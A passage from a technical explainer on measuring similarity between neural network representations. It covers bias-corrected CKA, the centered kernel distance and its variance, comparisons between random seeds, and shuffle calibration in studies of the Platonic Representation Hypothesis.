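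⟨k, h⟩ = E[k(x₁, x₂) h(x₁, x₂) + k(x₁, x₂) h(x₃, x₄) − 2 k(x₁, x₂) h(x₁, x₃)].

Here x₁ to x₄ are independent inputs, and the last two terms account for the centering. Averaging this expression over all choices of four different inputs gives an estimate without bias from the inputs. The full correction also averages only over pairs of different neurons.

In the earlier test with random linear layers, correcting for the inputs alone gave a score of 0.40, while the full correction recovered the true value of 1, even with small samples of neurons. The full correction also gave values close to 1 for separate groups of electrodes in the same brain region of one monkey. It does not push every comparison toward 1, since the corrected scores between the two monkeys were about 0.6 in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, 0.45 in the intermediate area V4, and 0.3 in inferior temporal cortex.

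A small bias remains because the score is a ratio of estimates. Chun and colleagues reduce it by averaging the three quantities over several samples before dividing. Xiong and colleagues prove by example that no estimator can remove the bias in every case. In their example, all of A's neurons respond to the inputs with the same pattern. Each of B's neurons has that pattern with probability p, and otherwise has a second pattern uncorrelated with the first. The true CKA is then p/√(2p² − 2p + 1). For a finite sample of B's neurons, the expected value of any estimate is a polynomial in p. The true CKA is not a polynomial in p, so the two cannot be equal over a range of p.

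### The centered kernel distance

Xiong and colleagues avoid the ratio by measuring a distance, which they call the centered kernel distance, or CKD:

CKD² = ⟨k, k⟩ + ⟨h, h⟩ − 2⟨k, h⟩.

CKD² is the mean squared difference between the two centered kernels over random pairs of inputs. Here k and h are the kernels that the two layers would have with infinitely many neurons of the same kind. Since the formula only adds and subtracts, unbiased estimates of the three terms give an unbiased estimate of CKD². Xiong and colleagues obtain them by leaving out coinciding inputs from every term and coinciding neurons from the first two. The estimate is sometimes negative, because when the true distance is zero, an unbiased estimate has to fall on both sides of zero. Unlike CKA, the distance depends on the overall size of the activations, so doubling all of A's activations changes it.

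For P inputs and layers of N_A and N_B neurons, the variance of the estimate is at most

C [CKD² ε + ε²], with ε = 1/P + 1/N_A + 1/N_B.

For equal widths, ε is 1/P + 2/N. The constant C depends on the fourth moment of a neuron's activation, which measures how often very large values occur. The rate does not depend on the input dimension.

The bound comes from counting overlaps between the many small groups of neurons and inputs over which the estimate is averaged. Two groups add to the variance only if they share a neuron or an input. They share exactly one with probability of order ε, and such a pair contributes at most an amount proportional to CKD². They share two or more with probability of order ε². The typical error of the squared distance therefore scales as √ε when the kernels differ and as ε when they are the same. If only the number of neurons or only the number of inputs grows,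 the error eventually stops falling, so Xiong and colleagues recommend using about as many inputs as neurons.

They tested the theory on pairs of untrained ReLU layers, with random inputs of length 1 in 10, 100 and 1,000 dimensions. The two layers' weights came from Gaussian distributions with different parameters, and earlier theory gave the exact distance between their kernels. The variance of the estimate stayed within the predicted rate as the numbers of inputs and neurons changed, and it did not get worse in high dimensions. With many inputs and neurons, the variance relative to CKD² was even lower in high dimensions, because the true distance was smaller. The true distance was never zero, so the experiment approached but did not include the limiting case of two seeds of the same layer.

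### Two seeds of the same random layer

Before training, the neurons in the first hidden layers of A and B are independent draws from one distribution, so the true distance between the layers is zero at every width. For simplicity, suppose that the P inputs are the only ones of interest, so that only the neurons are sampled. As before, ‖K‖² is the sum of squared entries of the expected centered table. For Gaussian neurons, the uncorrected squared distance between the tables of A and B has an expected value of 2(1 + D)/N times ‖K‖². The corrected estimate has an expected value of 0 and a standard deviation of about 4/N times ‖K‖². For D = 100, the results are as follows, with distances relative to ‖K‖².

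| Width | Squared distance, uncorrected | Squared distance, corrected | Plain CKA | Corrected CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.02 | 0 ± 0.04 | 0.50 | 1 ± 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 0 ± 0.004 | 0.91 | 1 ± 0.002 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0 ± 0.0004 | 0.99 | 1 ± 0.0002 |

The correction thus removes the width trend. If plain CKA between two first layers rises with width while the corrected score stays near 1, the rise comes from averaging over more neurons. Metric similarity analysis would need a separate correction, because noise also lowers its score by spreading the squared stretches apart.

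Lazy training hardly alters these numbers. It changes the feature kernel by order 1/N, which adds order 1/N² to the squared distance, less than the estimate's noise of order 1/N. The corrected distance is about zero whether both networks in a pair are trained, only one is, or neither is. To compare A with its own earlier state, an experimenter has to leave self-pairs also out of the numerator of the CKA formula, because the two layers have the same neurons. Chun and colleagues' estimator covers this case, which they needed for repeated recordings from the same electrodes.

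Plain CKA and the corrected score measure different things. Plain CKA measures the similarity of two networks' feature kernels. Two lazy networks with 100 neurons each have different kernels, and someone who freezes their activations and fits new output weights can get different results from them. Plain CKA is therefore the better choice for deciding whether one network can replace the other. The corrected score estimates how similar the distributions behind the neurons are, which makes it more suitable for studying what training did.

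In deeper layers, the correction removes only part of the width trend. The neurons in A's second hidden layer are independent of one another only when the first-layer activations are held fixed, and those activations differ between A and B. In a linear network, the expected second-layer kernel for a given first layer equals that first layer's kernel. Leaving out self-pairs in the second layer therefore amounts to comparing the first-layer kernels of A and B, including their random differences.

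With 1,000 neurons in each layer and D = 100, the plain CKA between the second layers of two such networks is about 0.83. The correction raises it to 0.91, the same as the plain CKA between the first layers. Widening the first layer would bring the corrected score closer to 1, but widening only the second would not. For L wide linear layers of equal width, the correction closes only about 1/L of the gap to 1 in the last layer. So if the corrected score in a deep layer still changes with width, that is not evidence of learning.

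To test whether a small corrected distance is compatible with zero, Xiong and colleagues suggest alternatives to the bootstrap, such as a permutation test. They warn that the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, is unreliable when the true distance is at or near zero. For two first layers, one could pool all 2N neurons, repeatedly split them at random into two groups of N, and recompute the distance for each split. If A and B differ only by seed, the distance for the original split should be typical of these values. In a deeper layer, this test could find a difference even between untrained networks, because all of A's neurons receive input from one random first layer and all of B's from another.

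### Calibration with shuffled inputs

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, correct for similarity that arises by chance. They keep A's activations as they are and randomly reorder the inputs in B, so that one photograph in A might be paired with a different photograph in B. They then recompute the similarity score and repeat this, in their experiments 200 times. If s is the original score and τ is a threshold that chance exceeds only about 5% of the time, the calibrated score is

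max((s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0).

A score at or below the threshold becomes 0, and a perfect score stays at 1. The method works for any similarity score with a maximum of 1. In tests with independent random activations, plain CKA rose with the ratio of neurons to inputs, but calibrated CKA stayed at 0.

Shi and colleagues give the chance level of CKA, its average over all ways of shuffling the inputs, as √(D_A D_B)/(P − 1), where D_A and D_B are the effective dimensions of the two centered tables. Another common score counts how many of an input's k nearest neighbors are the same in both networks. Its chance level is k/(P − 1) at any width.

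Two untrained networks can pass this test. For 1,000 inputs and two random layers of 1,000 Gaussian neurons whose expected table has D = 100, the plain CKA is 0.91. Each network's table has an effective dimension of about 91, so the chance level is 91/999, or 0.09. The calibrated score is about (0.91 − 0.09)/(1 − 0.09) = 0.90, almost the same as the plain CKA.

Shuffling breaks the link between A's and B's responses to the same image. A score above the threshold is evidence that these responses are related. But two untrained networks already respond to the same images in related ways, so a test for an effect of training needs the untrained pair as its baseline.

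Calibration and the correction for the number of neurons can also move a score in opposite directions. With 100 neurons per layer instead of 1,000, plain CKA is 0.50. Calibration lowers it to about 0.47, while correcting for the number of neurons by leaving out self-pairs raises it to about 1. Xiong and colleagues note that an empirical zero point does not correct for having only a sample of neurons.

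Shuffling does expose the trivial agreement between wide layers whose tables show all inputs as equally dissimilar. Reordering the inputs barely changes such a table, so in the earlier example with a plain CKA of 0.99, the chance level is also 0.99 and the calibrated score is about zero.

### Calibrating a maximum over layers

Gröger and colleagues developed their method to reexamine the Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Huh and colleagues (2024). According to this hypothesis, increasingly capable models converge on a common representation, even when some learn from images and others from text. Gröger and colleagues compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 images with captions. For each pair of models, they took the highest score over all pairs of layers.

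Deeper models have more pairs of layers to choose from, so their highest score is more likely to be high by chance. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues recomputed the maximum after every shuffle, using the same order of inputs in all of a model's layers. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the ranking of the language models by performance from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for nearest-neighbor overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are close to each other, but found little evidence that models converge on the overall geometry. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

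Shi and colleagues object that calibrating the highest CKA score across layers can erase a trend. CKA's chance level varies between layers because it depends on a layer's effective dimension. After shuffling, the highest score tends to come from the layers with the largest effective dimension, which may not be the layers with the highest original score. Suppose a small model has a highest CKA of 0.40 and a highest chance level of 0.10, which gives a calibrated score of 0.33. A larger model has a highest CKA of 0.45, but its highest chance level is 0.25 and comes from a different layer. Its calibrated score is 0.27, so calibration reverses the order of the two models. If the best-matching layers had a chance level of 0.10 in both models, calibrating those layers alone would give 0.33 and 0.39.

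Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models, each paired with 17 vision models. They measured the trend as the rank correlation between CKA and the size of the language model, averaged over the vision models.

| Language models | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibrating the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
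| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In the first three families, the largest chance level rose at least as fast as the original score. In the Pythia family, the original score rose much faster than the largest chance level, and the trend remained after calibration. When Shi and colleagues instead compared only the middle layer or only the last layer of each model, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families.

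The LLaMA-1 reversal is weak evidence on its own, because Shi and colleagues used only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, and no trend across three sizes can have an exact p-value below 1/6. Calibrating every pair of layers before taking the maximum also reversed the LLaMA-1 trend, to −0.88, although they had predicted that it would not, so the order of the two steps cannot fully explain the reversal. The results do show that a calibrated maximum is an unreliable guide to whether larger models converge, which Shi and colleagues leave open.

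For two seeds of the same architecture, an experimenter can avoid the problem by comparing layers at the same depth instead of searching over layers.

### Expected results of each check

The corrected distance is most useful with the controls for learning. In the earlier example of infinitely wide linear networks with eight inputs, the squared distance between two seeds trained on the same labels is 0, with or without feature learning. For feature learning with γ₀ = 1, the squared distance summed over all pairs of inputs is 4 between a trained and an untrained network, and 8 between networks trained on the two sets of labels. For lazy training, both distances are 0. At finite width, small differences between the error signals of two feature-learning seeds add a squared distance of order 1/N, which the correction does not remove.

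Neuron matching is less informative, because the best matches in wide networks improve only if training concentrates the neurons' activations along fewer directions.

The table below lists what each check should give for two seeds of the same architecture, on inputs where some pairs are more alike than others. "Derived" entries follow from the theory of wide networks or from the calculations above. The measured entries for feature-learning networks come from image classifiers studied by Kornblith, Morcos, Li and their colleagues. At least Kornblith's and Morcos's networks were probably not lazy.

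| Check | Untrained pair | Lazily trained pair | Feature-learning pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CKA | Rises toward 1 with width (derived; measured for linear layers) | Nearly the same as for the untrained pair (derived) | Rises toward 1 with width (measured) |
| Corrected distance, first hidden layer | 0 on average at every width (derived; corrected CKA of about 1 measured for linear layers) | About 0 at every width (derived) | Close to 0 in wide networks (derived) |
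| Shuffled baseline | Score above chance (derived) | Score above chance (derived) | Score above chance (derived) |
| Untrained baseline, with one network trained and one untrained | Provides the baseline | CKA nearly the same as for the untrained pair (derived) | Less similar than two trained networks (measured) |
| Changed labels in one network | No effect without training (derived) | No effect in the wide limit (derived) | Less similar in later layers (measured) |
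| Neuron matching | Depends on width and effective dimension (derived) | Nearly the same as for the untrained pair (derived) | Best correlations from about 0.3 to nearly 1 in a first layer (measured, without an untrained comparison) |
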